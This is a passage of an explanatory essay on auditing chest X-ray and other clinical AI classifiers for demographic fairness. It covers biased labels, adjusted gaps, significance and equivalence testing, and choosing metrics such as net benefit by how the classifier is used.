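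Although the study did not compare demographic groups, it implies that a group with more patients who have a long history of chest disease may have a lower AUROC, even when the classifier performs equally well for patients with the same history. An auditor could check this by matching the groups on pre-test probability. The accuracy of that estimate depends on the notes, though, and Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues point out that poorer patients may have less contact with the healthcare system. Their records could make them look healthier than they are.

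### When ill patients have a healthy label

Matching can't correct a wrong label. Suppose a group has 1,000 patients, 200 of whom are ill, but doctors missed the illness in 50 of them. The records then show 150 ill patients and 850 healthy ones. Suppose also that one classifier labels all 1,000 patients correctly, while another reproduces the records, including the 50 missed cases.

| | Perfect classifier, judged by the labels | Copying classifier, judged by the labels | Copying classifier, judged by the truth |
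|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| FPR | 5.9% | 0% | 0% |
| PPV | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| AUROC | 0.97 | 1 | 0.88 |
| ECE | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |

(Both classifiers give a score of 1 to patients they call ill and 0 to everyone else.)

Scored against the labels, the perfect classifier appears to raise 50 false alarms, which is 5.9% of the 850 patients labeled healthy and 25% of its positive calls. The classifier that copies the labels appears to make no errors, but it misses a quarter of the patients who are ill.

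If a second group of 1,000 patients also has 200 who are ill, but all its labels are correct, both classifiers are perfect in that group, and any shortfall in the table becomes a gap between the groups. Measured against the labels, the perfect classifier has gaps in FPR, PPV, AUROC and calibration, and an equalised-odds score of 0.06 if the score is the larger of the TPR and FPR gaps. The copying classifier has no gap on any of these metrics, although its true sensitivity is 25 points lower in the first group. An auditor who chose the classifier with the smaller measured gaps would therefore pick the one that misses ill patients.

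No combination of these metrics can show whether the 50 patients are really healthy. Another hospital could have identical images, scores and labels, but with 50 patients who really are healthy, so the copying classifier would be right about everyone there. An audit calculates every metric from scores, labels and groups, and these are the same in both hospitals, so every metric must give the same result in both.

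Demographic parity doesn't use the labels. It would flag the copying classifier, which predicts disease in 15% of the first group and 20% of the second, and pass the perfect one. Those results are correct only because the disease is equally common in both groups, which the auditor can't learn from the labels.

Real classifiers rarely copy labels exactly. Suppose instead that doctors miss a random quarter of the first group's illnesses, whatever the image looks like, and that the classifier can recognise the group. Among this group's images with a true risk of 60%, only 45% are labelled ill, so the classifier learns to score them 0.45. At a threshold of 0.5, it flags patients in this group only when their true risk is at least 67%, compared with 50% in the other group.

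Measured sensitivity is fairly reliable in this case because the patients labeled ill are a random sample of all ill patients, so the audit would find the lower sensitivity. But it would also show a recorded prevalence of 15% in one group and 20% in the other, and an auditor could easily conclude that the disease is rarer in the first group and that patient mix explains the gap. If doctors mainly miss the faint cases, measured sensitivity becomes unreliable too. The cases labeled ill are then the more obvious ones, so the classifier's measured sensitivity will be too high.

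Detecting the problem requires information from outside the labels, such as a new reading of the images, a more accurate test or a record of what later happened to the patients. Not every image needs relabelling. If radiologists re-read 200 randomly chosen images labelled healthy from each group in the example, they should find about 12 ill patients in the first group and none in the second, provided they can see the disease in the images.

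### Adjusted and unadjusted gaps

An unadjusted gap in sensitivity or underdiagnosis compares all the ill patients in each group. An adjusted gap compares patients who are alike in age, disease or whatever else the auditor controls for. In this invented example, the classifier misses more illness in younger patients than in older ones, at the same rates in both groups:

| | Younger ill patients missed | Older ill patients missed | Share of ill patients who are younger | All ill patients missed |
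|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 30% | 10% | 20% | 14% |
| Group B | 30% | 10% | 50% | 20% |

The gap is 6 points before adjustment for age and zero after. This is useful to a developer because it suggests that the classifier performs worse on younger patients rather than on group B as such. Improving it for younger patients would also narrow the gap. Until then, for every 1,000 ill patients in each group, the classifier misses 60 more in group B, and the adjusted figure does not show this difference.

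The same applies to the Boston results for No finding. The adjusted rates of 21% and 20% suggest that the classifier treats Black and White patients of similar age and disease similarly. The unadjusted rate of 25% is still the share of images of ill Black patients that it called healthy, which is the harm that concerns Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues. An audit needs both adjusted and unadjusted rates to show whether the classifier treats similar patients alike and how often it calls ill patients in each group healthy.

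Adjustment can also uncover a gap. Suppose only 20% of the ill patients in a group C are younger, and the classifier misses 40% of the younger ill patients and 15% of the older ones. It misses 20% overall, the same as in group B, even though it does worse for group C at both ages.

Whether adjusting for patient mix can explain a gap depends on why the groups differ. In *No Fair Lunch*, Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023) suggest asking whether the difference would remain if the classifier were used in a setting free of bias. Alzheimer's disease would still be more common in older people, so a classifier that reads brain scans should take age into account. But if some racial groups have less access to skin clinics, the prevalence of skin cancer in a clinic's images may differ by race only because of who gets an appointment. That difference should not persist in a fair system, so a classifier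 shouldn't learn it.

The disease itself can also look different between groups. If doctors in one region refer patients for ultrasound later than doctors in another, their patients' scans will show more advanced disease. Adjusting for disease stage might remove the performance gap between the regions, but it would also hide evidence that some patients are scanned too late.

Jones and colleagues stress that an auditor can't tell from the data alone which kind of difference they are looking at, because fair and unfair causes can produce the same statistical pattern. The auditor also has to know how the patients came to be scanned and who labelled their images.

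Adjusting for prevalence needs the most care because auditors usually estimate it from the same labels that may be biased, whereas age is recorded independently of the diagnosis. If a group's recorded prevalence is low because doctors overlook its illnesses, the adjustment treats the missed diagnoses as a real difference in disease rates. Before adjusting for prevalence, auditors should re-read a sample of the images labelled healthy in each group.

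## Telling a real gap from chance

An auditor should check that a gap is larger than chance alone would produce before looking for its cause. Every audit tests a sample of patients, and another sample would give slightly different metric values for each group.

### Why equal groups still show a gap

Suppose a classifier has a true FPR of 20% in each of four groups, and the test set has 100 images without the finding from each group. A group will have 20 false positives on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 4, so one group might have 16 and another 24. An auditor who subtracts the lowest rate from the highest always compares the two most extreme groups, so the expected gap is about 2.06 standard deviations, or 8 percentage points. Chance would produce a gap of more than 14 or 15 points in only 5% of samples.

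Splitting the same images into more groups makes this worse, because there are more values to pick from and each rests on fewer images. This table divides 3,200 images without the finding, again with a true FPR of 20% everywhere:

| Groups | Images in each | Gap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (sex) | 1,600 | 1 point |
| 4 (race) | 800 | 3 points |
| 8 (race and sex) | 400 | 6 points |
| 32 (race, sex and four age bands) | 100 | 17 points |

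Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found the same upward bias in every summary of group differences they examined, including the ratio of highest to lowest and the variance between groups. The variance is the easiest to correct. On average, the observed variance exceeds the true variance by the groups' average sampling variance, which an auditor can estimate and subtract.

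An ordinary confidence interval can suggest a performance gap where none exists. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups of 50 people with identical true performance and calculated intervals for the variance in performance between groups by bootstrapping, which means drawing new samples from the original one. In 1,000 repetitions, no interval included the true value of zero, even when they subtracted the sampling variance once. Bootstrapping adds a second round of noise to the noise already in the sample, and when they subtracted both, 99.7% of the intervals included zero.

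A gap's 95% interval can exclude zero even when the gap is consistent with chance, which can mislead readers of imaging audits. One pneumothorax classifier that Lotfinia and colleagues tested had a race gap in AUROC of 0.041, with a 95% interval from 0.017 to 0.112, but the corrected p value was 0.54.

### Which images each metric uses

Sensitivity depends only on images with the finding, FPR only on images without it, and AUROC on both. Suppose two groups have 1,000 images each, from different patients, and a prevalence of 10%:

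| | Images used per group | Standard error in each group | Smallest significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPR of 20% | 900 | 1.3 points | 4 points |
| Sensitivity of 80% | 100 | 4 points | 11 points |
| AUROC of 0.88 | 100 and 900 | 0.022 | 0.06 |

(The standard error is the typical distance between a sample's value and the true one. "Significant" here means p below 0.05.)

If the groups differed by 6 points in both FPR and sensitivity, the p value would be about 0.0015 for FPR and 0.29 for sensitivity. An auditor would report a gap in FPR but not in sensitivity, although the two gaps are the same size. AUROC has a similar weakness because the scarcer images, those with the finding, limit its precision. Even an unlimited supply of images without the finding would barely reduce its standard error.

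Published results show the same effect. In Glocker and colleagues' Stanford data, the race gap for No finding was 5 points in sensitivity and 3 points in FPR. When Lotfinia and colleagues tested these gaps, the p value was 0.14 for sensitivity and 0.007 for FPR. The smallest race group had 312 images with the label, which are used to calculate sensitivity, and 2,434 without it, which are used to calculate FPR. However, the FPR test treated every image as independent, and its p value rose to 0.22 after accounting for patients with several images.

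### Resampling patients instead of images

The Boston test set that Lotfinia and colleagues used has 44,636 images from 11,179 patients, or about four per patient. If an old scar causes a false alarm on one of a patient's images, it will probably cause one on the others. In the extreme case where the classifier always gave all four images the same result, the true standard error would be twice the one calculated by treating the images as independent.

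Their test deals with both repeated images and the upward bias of highest-minus-lowest gaps:

1. Calculate the metric in each group and subtract the lowest value from the highest. This is the observed gap.
2. Draw patients at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the test set. Include all of a patient's images each time that patient comes up.
3. Recalculate the metric in each group and subtract the group's value in the full test set. This step is called recentring.
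4. Subtract the lowest of these differences from the highest to get one chance gap.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are 1,000 chance gaps, and count how many are at least as large as the observed gap.

Here is one invented resample:

| FPR | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full test set | 25% | 20% | 18% | 17% |
| Resample | 27% | 19% | 20% | 16% |
| Difference | +2 | −1 | +2 | −1 |

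The observed gap is 8 points. Without recentring, this resample would give a gap of 11 points, which includes any real differences between the groups. Recentring removes those differences and leaves only the sampling noise, which gives a chance gap of 3 points. If 39 of the 1,000 chance gaps were 8 points or more, the p value would be (39 + 1) ÷ (1,000 + 1) = 0.04.

Lotfinia and colleagues also checked the test on shuffled race labels without adding noise to any group's scores. With no real gap left to find, a sound test should give a p value below 0.05 about 5% of the time. They made 100 shuffles and tested 13 findings with two encoders in each:

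| Share of tests with p below 0.05 | Counting images as independent | Resampling patients |
|---|---|---|
| FPR | 52% | 5% |
| Sensitivity | 21% | 6% |
| AUROC | 13% | 6% |

An auditor who estimates chance gaps from the number of images could therefore report a race gap in FPR about half the time when the race labels are random. The problem is probably worst for FPR because patients tend to have several images without a given finding and fewer with it. Across the real patient groups, chance gaps in FPR were about 2.1 times as large when estimated by resampling patients as when estimated from the number of images, as if the test set had less than a quarter as many images.

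### Nine published studies, tested again

In their rougher test of published studies, Lotfinia and colleagues simulated chance gaps from the published group sizes, because the papers don't provide the individual scores needed to resample patients. They could do this for nine of the 22 studies they examined. At most 1 of the 34 AUROC gaps was significant, but 36 of the 49 error-rate gaps were. Of the 21 error-rate gaps from chest X-ray studies, 16 remained significant after the researchers enlarged the chance gaps to allow for repeated images.

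One of these came from the 2021 underdiagnosis study, where the underdiagnosis rate differed by 12 points between groups defined by race and sex. Chance alone would produce a gap of about 2 points, or 4 after allowing for repeated images, so the 12-point gap is very unlikely to be noise.

The totals exaggerate the contrast between the metrics, though. Twenty of the 34 AUROC gaps come from one study of pancreatic cancer on CT scans, which tested ten versions of a model and had only 75 patients in its smallest age group. Only two of the nine studies supplied both kinds of gap, and they show the same pattern on much less evidence. None of their 10 AUROC gaps was significant, compared with 14 of their 20 error-rate gaps (11 with the allowance).

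The AUROC test can also miss real gaps. Lotfinia and colleagues simulated studies in which one group's AUROC was 0.10 lower than the others'. The test typically detected the gap in 71% of studies with one formula for sampling error and 37% with a more conservative one. The first formula also gave false positives in up to 31% of simulated studies with equal AUROCs, compared with at most 9% for the conservative one.

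### Intersectional groups and multiple tests

The smallest groups often produce the largest gaps. In Roy and colleagues' synthetic health records, groups defined by both race and insurance had an average equalised-odds gap of 0.70, larger than for any single attribute. But the smallest group had only about three patients with the disease, and with three, sensitivity can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. Roy and colleagues sensibly don't present this gap as a finding.

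*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates how extreme a small group's results must be to count as evidence. If a classifier calls 30% of all patients negative, a group of 10 needs at least 6 negative calls for the difference to be significant. If it calls half of all patients negative, the group needs 9. Setting a minimum group size avoids noisy results from small groups, but then nobody checks how the classifier performs for patients in those groups. Lum and colleagues warn that this may marginalise them further.

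Testing many groups creates another problem. If an auditor runs 32 independent tests and no real gaps exist, the chance of at least one p value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95³² = 81%. Three corrections are common:

- Bonferroni divides 0.05 by the number of tests, so each p value must be below 0.0016.
- Holm–Bonferroni applies that limit to the smallest p value, then 0.05 ÷ 31 to the next, and so on until one fails.
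- Benjamini–Hochberg allows some false positives but limits their expected share among the significant results. It compares the smallest p value with 0.05 × 1/32, the second with 0.05 × 2/32, and so on. The largest p value that meets its limit is significant, and so are all the smaller ones.

Suppose the three smallest p values are 0.001, 0.003 and 0.004, and the rest are above 0.05. The first two methods accept only one gap, while Benjamini–Hochberg accepts all three. Lotfinia and colleagues used Benjamini–Hochberg, and Sutariya and Petersen used Holm–Bonferroni in their toolbox. No correction works properly if the auditor looks at the results and then tests only the groups that stand out.

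Comparing every pair of 32 groups would take 496 tests. Sutariya and Petersen reduce this to 32 by comparing each group with its complement, which they define as patients who differ from the group on every attribute. The complement of women under 25 is therefore men aged 25 and over, which leaves out older women and younger men. Other researchers define the complement as everyone outside the group.

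The choice of comparison group can change the size of the gap. Suppose sensitivity is 60% for younger patients and 80% for older ones, whatever their sex, and each of the four groups has the same number of ill patients. Sensitivity for younger women is then 20 points lower than for older men but only 13 points lower than for everyone else combined. Neither comparison shows that sensitivity is just as low for younger men, so an auditor who finds an intersectional gap should also examine each attribute separately.

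### Searching for groups that nobody has named

The recorded attributes may not be the ones that affect a classifier most. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, used a clustering program to search for other groups in 223,228 Stanford chest X-rays. The program grouped images by their general visual features and by the predictions of a classifier that detects an enlarged heart. The researchers fitted the clusters on one set of images and measured the gaps on another, so the clusters couldn't simply reflect chance errors in the test images.

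Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the 15 clusters, compared with 80% to 94% across groups based on recorded data such as sex, race and X-ray view. The clusters mostly reflected how the X-ray was taken and whether devices such as tubes were visible, and had little to do with race.

Part of the wider range comes from the clustering method. The cluster with the lowest accuracy had a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 2%, so the classifier labeled almost every image in it positive. Because the program uses the classifier's predictions to form clusters, it can group positive predictions in one cluster and negative predictions in others. That would create large gaps in sensitivity and specificity even if the classifier worked equally well for every kind of patient. The significance tests also counted images rather than patients, so some of the p values are probably too low.

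The search still led the researchers to notice many pacemakers in the cluster with the second-lowest accuracy. After they retrained the classifier to do better on that cluster, balanced accuracy on images with pacemakers rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. Only 200 test images were annotated for pacemakers, so that gain could easily be chance.

### Why "no significant gap" doesn't mean equal

As with the AUROC gaps in Boston, a gap that isn't statistically significant may still be real. The age gap in Roy and colleagues' synthetic records averaged 0.11 and was not significant for any of 16 diseases. But their test could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.33 or more, so the result is only weak evidence that the models worked equally well at all ages.

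An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof by assuming that the gap is large enough to matter unless the data show otherwise. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) explains the procedure for comparing training methods, and it works the same way for two patient groups. The auditor first chooses a margin, the largest gap too small to matter. Two one-sided tests then check whether the data rule out a true gap at least that large in both directions. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the groups' signed difference lies entirely between minus and plus the margin.

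With a margin of 5 points, the possible results look like this:

| 90% interval for the difference | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| −2 to +3 points | Equivalent |
| +1 to +3 points | A real difference, but too small to matter |
| −4 to +12 points | Not enough data to tell |
| +6 to +12 points | A difference larger than the margin |

An ordinary significance test would find no gap in the first and third rows, but only the first row gives any assurance. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) argues that regulators should prefer equivalence tests for this reason. Under an ordinary test, a company can pass an audit by supplying too little data, and a company with a very large dataset may fail over a trivial gap.

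*Deep Learning Estimation of Forced Expiratory Volume in One Second/Forced Vital Capacity* (Nashnoush, D'Couto and colleagues, 2026) tested for both difference and equivalence between groups in a model that detects obstructed airflow from chest X-rays. The test set had 3,273 examinations from 708 patients. Of 54 comparisons between groups, 13 showed a significant difference, none met the 5-point margin for equivalence, and the other 41 were inconclusive. For example, sensitivity was 8 points higher in men than in women, with a 95% interval from 0 to 17. To count as equivalent, a comparison's 95% interval had to fit within the margin. This is stricter than using the usual 90% interval, but most of the intervals were probably too wide to meet either standard.

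The number of images that an equivalence test of an error rate needs in each group is roughly

17 × rate × (1 − rate) ÷ margin²

This gives an 80% chance of success when the groups are equal and each image comes from a different patient. For a sensitivity of 80% and a margin of 5 points, each group needs about 1,100 images with the finding, or about 11,000 patients at a prevalence of 10%. For an FPR of 20% and the same margin, each group needs about 1,100 images without the finding, which takes only about 1,200 patients. The Boston test set of Lotfinia and colleagues has 552 Hispanic patients, too few for either comparison.

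Few studies come close to these sample sizes. In *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026) reviewed 545 studies of commercial radiology products and found that only 77 gave results by sex, age or race along with the size of each group. They also estimated that 14 of 21 tuberculosis datasets may be too small for comparing the sexes. Their threshold of about 139 tuberculosis patients of each sex is lenient. It is enough to estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 points in each group, but reliably detecting a drop from 90% to 85% between the sexes would take about 680 patients of each sex.

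Large screening studies have the same difficulty because cancer is rare. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* included 45,602 women, but 25 of its 29 subgroups had fewer than 300 cancers. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested whether the AI's sensitivity was at most 5 points below a human reader's within each subgroup. In one deprivation band, the AI's sensitivity was 7 points higher than the reader's, but it failed the test because the interval for the difference ran from 10 points lower to 24 points higher.

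The margin also has to suit the metric. A 5-point margin for sensitivity allows up to 50 more missed cases per 1,000 ill patients in one group than in another. A margin of 0.05 for AUROC is about twice as loose. With bell curves like those in the earlier examples, a fall in AUROC from 0.88 to 0.83 lowers sensitivity from 80% to 70% at an FPR of 20%.

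## Choosing metrics by how the classifier is used

A missed effusion does more harm if no radiologist ever reads the image than if one reads it an hour later. An auditor who knows how the classifier's score is used can work out which errors affect patients and compare demographic groups on those errors.

### Ruling out disease without a human reader

Suppose a hospital lets a classifier clear the images it classifies as normal, and radiologists read only the rest. No radiologist sees the image of an ill patient whom the classifier clears, so the most harmful gap between demographic groups is in how often the classifier misses illness. If it doesn't clear a healthy patient's image, a radiologist reads the image as usual, which takes some time but does the patient little harm.

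There are two ways to count the missed illness. In the calibrated two-group example, imagine that the hospital clears every image that scores 0.2. (A real hospital would clear images only at a much lower risk, but the arithmetic works the same way.)

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Images cleared, of 1,000 | 200 | 500 |
| Ill patients among them | 40 | 100 |
| Share of cleared patients who are ill | 20% | 20% |
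| Share of ill patients who are cleared | 7% | 24% |

The two percentages are the false discovery rate and the underdiagnosis rate for No finding. The false discovery rate is the same in both groups because the scores are calibrated, so a clear report is equally trustworthy in each. But an ill patient in B is more than three times as likely as one in the other group to miss the human reading that might have found the disease. The underdiagnosis rate is therefore the better metric for deciding whether to remove the human reader.

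AUROC is less useful for a rule-out system because most of the area under the curve comes from thresholds that would clear far too many ill patients. Petersen and colleagues suggest using the partial area under the curve when only some thresholds matter. Sample size is also a problem, since a good system misses very few cases. If an auditor finds no misses among 100 ill patients in a group, the true miss rate could still be as high as 3%.

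### Flagging images for a radiologist

If a radiologist reads every image, a finding the classifier fails to flag does less harm, though the missing flag may falsely reassure a hurried reader. False flags can lead to extra scans and biopsies if the radiologist accepts them. Sensitivity, FPR and PPV at the vendor's threshold all matter, but they measure only the classifier, and the patient's result also depends on how the radiologist uses it.

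The gap between groups in the classifier's sensitivity can differ a lot from the gap when radiologists use the classifier. Suppose radiologists working alone find 80% of cases in both groups, and the classifier flags 70% of cases in one group and 60% in the other. If the classifier's misses are unrelated to the radiologists' misses, and radiologists accept every correct flag, together they find 94% of cases in the first group and 92% in the second, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to 2. But if, in the second group, the classifier flags only cases that radiologists would have found anyway, together they still find 80% there, and the gap grows to 14 points.

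A reader study can measure this directly by having radiologists read images with and without the classifier. Draft guidance from the US FDA in January 2025 describes such studies as usually the main evidence for imaging tools that assist a clinician. An auditor could report each group's sensitivity and FPR under both conditions, which would also show whether the classifier widened a gap already present in the radiologists' own readings.

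### Ordering a worklist

A worklist puts the images with the highest scores first. Every patient eventually gets a reading, so the harm is delay. The length of the delay depends on how a patient ranks against everyone else in the queue, which AUROC computed within a group doesn't measure.

Petersen and colleagues show that a group can be under-represented among the highest-scoring patients even when scores are calibrated and AUROCs are equal across groups. In their example, two equally large groups have prevalences of two-thirds and one-third, every score equals the patient's true risk, and the groups' ROC curves are identical. Yet at many thresholds, one group makes up a much smaller share of the selected patients than of the patients who have the condition.

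The same thing happens with groups A and B, where B has 410 of the 1,000 cases, or 41%:

| Part of the worklist | Images | From group B | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 0.8 | 700 | 200 | 29% |
| Score of 0.5 or more | 1,300 | 500 | 38% |
| Whole list | 2,000 | 1,000 | 50% |

Petersen and colleagues summarise this over the whole list with a measure they call expected under-representation. At each of a set of thresholds drawn from the actual scores, they divide the group's share of selected patients by its share of cases and count any ratio above 1 as 1. They then average the ratios. Despite the name, lower values mean more under-representation, and 1 means none. The value is 0.88 for B and 0.95 for A. A's value is also below 1 because A has 59% of the cases but makes up only half of the whole list.

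Hospitals may find waiting time easier to interpret. If a radiologist reads one image a minute and takes images with equal scores in random order, ill patients in A wait about 10 hours on average, and those in B about 15. If the whole list were in random order, both groups would wait nearly 17 hours on average. The classifier therefore shortens the average wait for ill patients in both groups, but more so in A. These averages don't show the long waits at the bottom of the list. A quarter of B's ill patients score 0.2 and wait about 27 hours, compared with 7% of A's.

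A hospital could reserve 41% of the first 700 places for B by replacing 87 images from A that scored 0.8 with 87 from B that scored 0.5. Those 700 readings would then find about 534 cases instead of 560. Petersen and colleagues describe this as a conflict between accurate risk scores and fair representation, because scores generally can't provide both when the groups' true risks have different distributions. They suggest that a hospital can derive a fairer ranking from the scores but should no longer treat the adjusted values as risks.

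I would not assume that every such imbalance is unfair.

If the scores are accurate, patients in group A come first because they are more likely to be ill. The imbalance is harder to defend if the classifier is less certain about one group. In Petersen and colleagues' depression model, groups with higher AUROCs tended to get more extreme scores, so their members were selected earlier than members of groups with lower AUROCs.

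### Showing a risk to a clinician

Some systems show the score to a doctor, who weighs it with the patient's symptoms and history before deciding. No single threshold determines the decision, so a gap in error rates at a threshold of 0.5 may not reflect the decisions doctors make. Petersen and colleagues argue that a risk score is fair if it is equally informative about each group's true risks, which requires similar calibration and ranking accuracy across groups.

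Calibration matters most near the risk at which a doctor's decision changes. Suppose a doctor orders a CT scan when the risk is at least 25%, and a score of 0.30 means a true risk of 20% in one group and 40% in another. The doctor would scan patients with this score in both groups, although those in the first group fall below the 25% threshold. A calibration curve for each group would show that the score overstates risk in the first group and understates it in the second. The gap in expected calibration error (ECE) between the groups might not reveal this, because ECE ignores the direction of the error and both scores are off by 10 points.

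The doctor also needs to know whether the score already reflects the patient's group. A doctor who lowers a calibrated score because the disease is rarer in that group counts the lower prevalence twice.

### 63 metrics, one of them about clinical benefit

Researchers have proposed many more fairness metrics than these four uses need. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2026), a review in *The Lancet Digital Health*, found 63 metrics in 42 papers. Only 19 of those metrics were designed for health care.

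| What the metric compares | Number of metrics |
|---|---|
| Scores or positive calls, without using the true labels | 15 |
| Ranking accuracy | 12 |
| Calibration | 5 |
| Overall accuracy of the scores, such as the Brier score | 5 |
| Particular error rates or predictive values at a threshold | 18 |
| Summaries of all errors at a threshold, such as accuracy | 7 |
| Clinical benefit at a threshold | 1 |

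The reviewers recommend comparing AUROC between groups along with calibration, preferably using a calibration plot for each group. They accept sensitivity and FPR gaps with caution, if the auditor reports both and there is a clinical reason for the threshold. They advise against equalised-odds scores because it is unclear how to combine the two rates, and against AUPRC because it favours groups with higher prevalence.

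They also advise against cross-group AUROC for now, since few researchers have tested it in health care. That seems too strict for a worklist, where comparisons between groups determine who waits. An auditor could instead report waiting times, which need no new metric.

Matos and colleagues prefer ensuring a minimum acceptable performance for every group to pursuing equality regardless of the trade-offs. They note that a drop in AUROC from 0.90 to 0.80 may have quite different consequences from a drop from 0.70 to 0.60. Subgroup net benefit is the only metric they found that directly addresses consequences. They recommend it when there is a clear clinical rationale, although it still needs more testing.

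### Net benefit

Net benefit counts the correct positive calls and subtracts the false alarms, after weighting the false alarms by how much harm they do:

net benefit = true positives ÷ patients − (false positives ÷ patients) × t/(1 − t)

Here t is the risk at which acting and not acting are equally good, so the expected benefit of acting on an ill patient, t × benefit, equals the expected harm of acting on a healthy one, (1 − t) × harm. The harm of a false alarm is therefore t/(1 − t) times the benefit of a correct call. At t = 0.6, the harm is 1.5 times the benefit, a ratio that might suit a risky treatment but would be far too high for most screening.

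In the calibrated two-group example, with t = 0.6, the results are:

| | A, threshold 0.6 | B, threshold 0.6 | B, threshold 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives per patient | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| False positives per patient | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| Net benefit | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.025 |

Lowering B's threshold brings the classifier closer to equalised odds by narrowing the gaps in sensitivity and FPR, but it removes three-quarters of the net benefit for B, the group the change was meant to help. Net benefit falls because the lower threshold adds 300 positive calls for patients with a 50% risk, and the hospital has judged that acting is worthwhile only at a risk of 60% or more.

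If acting were worthwhile at 40%, the lower threshold would raise net benefit from 0.13 to 0.18 for B and from 0.33 to 0.38 for A, so the hospital should use it for both groups.

This argument depends on accurate labels. Suppose doctors have overlooked illness in B, and the true risk for its images scored 0.5 is 70%. The 300 extra calls would then add 0.075 to B's net benefit instead of subtracting 0.075. The argument also depends on errors being equally harmful in both groups. If patients in B are less likely to get another appointment, a missed case may do them more harm, and acting at a 50% risk could be right for them even though it is wrong for A.

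### Comparing net benefit between groups

A's net benefit of 0.25 doesn't mean that the classifier leaves A better off than B. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, point out that the usual formula leaves out the burden of disease. If a hospital treats nobody, net benefit is 0 in every group, although the group with more disease suffers more. Their subgroup version puts the burden back:

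subgroup net benefit = 1 − prevalence + λ × net benefit

The factor λ is the effectiveness of treatment, from 0 for useless to 1 for fully effective. A value of 1 for the whole formula means that the disease places no burden on the group. With λ = 1, the example gives:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody treated | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Threshold of 0.6 for both | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| B's threshold lowered to 0.4 | 0.66 | 0.615 |

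The shared threshold benefits both groups and narrows the difference between them from 0.18 to 0.03, because group A has more disease to treat. Lowering group B's threshold makes B worse off than A and does not benefit A.

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues tried the metric on models that used clinical data, not images, from UK Biobank, a large British health study. One model predicted type 2 diabetes in 477,558 people to decide who should join a prevention programme. With nobody treated, the gap between the white and Asian groups was equivalent to 421 people free of diabetes per 10,000. Using a model that included ethnicity narrowed it to 373. A model without ethnicity underestimated the risk for Asian people and benefited them less. Enrolling a random 5% of people also narrowed the gap, but only because needless treatment harmed both groups.

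Pfohl and colleagues found in 2022 that training a model to satisfy a fairness condition typically doesn't raise net benefit either (*Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, as reported in *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). They preferred to train the model normally and adjust the thresholds afterwards.

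Net benefit covers one decision, but care often involves several. In *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) traced the consequences past the first decision for UTICalc, a calculator that estimates the risk of urinary infection in young children with a fever. It recommends collecting urine with a catheter when the risk is 2% or more. Its developers removed race from the inputs in 2022, which significantly narrowed the sensitivity gap between Black and other children.

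The researchers then modelled what would follow, including urine tests, antibiotics and resistant infections, and valued each outcome by its likely medical costs. The racial gap in expected outcomes fell from 0.015 to 0.007 on a scale where the average was 0.95, but they report that this change was not significant (p = 0.44). They conclude that fairer predictions need not lead to fairer outcomes. This is plausible, but their evidence for it is weak because the estimated gap halved, the comparison covered only 292 children, and the p value is hard to reconcile with the small standard deviation reported for the change.

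### Should each group have its own threshold?

Separate thresholds are most justified when the same classifier score corresponds to different risks in different groups, but recalibrating each group's scores solves the same problem and also gives doctors accurate risks.

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues modelled lung cancer screening in which the best threshold would select nearly 5% of people for a CT scan, but the health service could scan only 3% or 1%. Lowering the threshold for the most deprived fifth of the population, and raising it for everyone else, increased the deprived group's benefit by up to 4.2 per 10,000 people under the 3% limit. The overall benefit varied by only 0.8 per 10,000 across the options they considered. A health service that wants to reduce inequality might reasonably accept that trade-off, although both effects are small.

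When scores are calibrated and capacity is sufficient, separate thresholds for each group are harder to defend because they treat people with the same risk differently. They can also hide discrimination. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a decision maker who sorts defendants into risk categories using a different cut-off for each group, then detains everyone labelled "high risk". This jails some members of one group but not equally risky members of the other.

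Setting a separate threshold for each group is also unreliable when the groups are small. If a hospital sets a threshold to catch 80% of cases in a group with 50 known cases, the threshold's true sensitivity could easily be anywhere from 70% to 90%. Two groups of that size could have a gap of 8 points by chance, even if the classifier worked identically in both and a shared threshold would have left no gap.

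Race is also a social category, and if thresholds are set by race, a patient whose recorded race changes could get a different result from the same image. Anderson and colleagues warn that using race as a stand-in for biology can bring stereotypes into a model, but that removing it can introduce other biases. The UK Biobank diabetes model is an example of the second problem. Where the X-ray view or the scanner explains a gap, setting thresholds by view or scanner avoids the need to use race.

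The law may also limit the choice. In 2024 the US health department adopted a rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in federally funded health care. The rule requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, sex or age as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. It doesn't forbid every such use, but using different thresholds for different racial groups would probably attract scrutiny. In the European Union, data protection law allows hospitals to process data on racial or ethnic origin only under specific exceptions.

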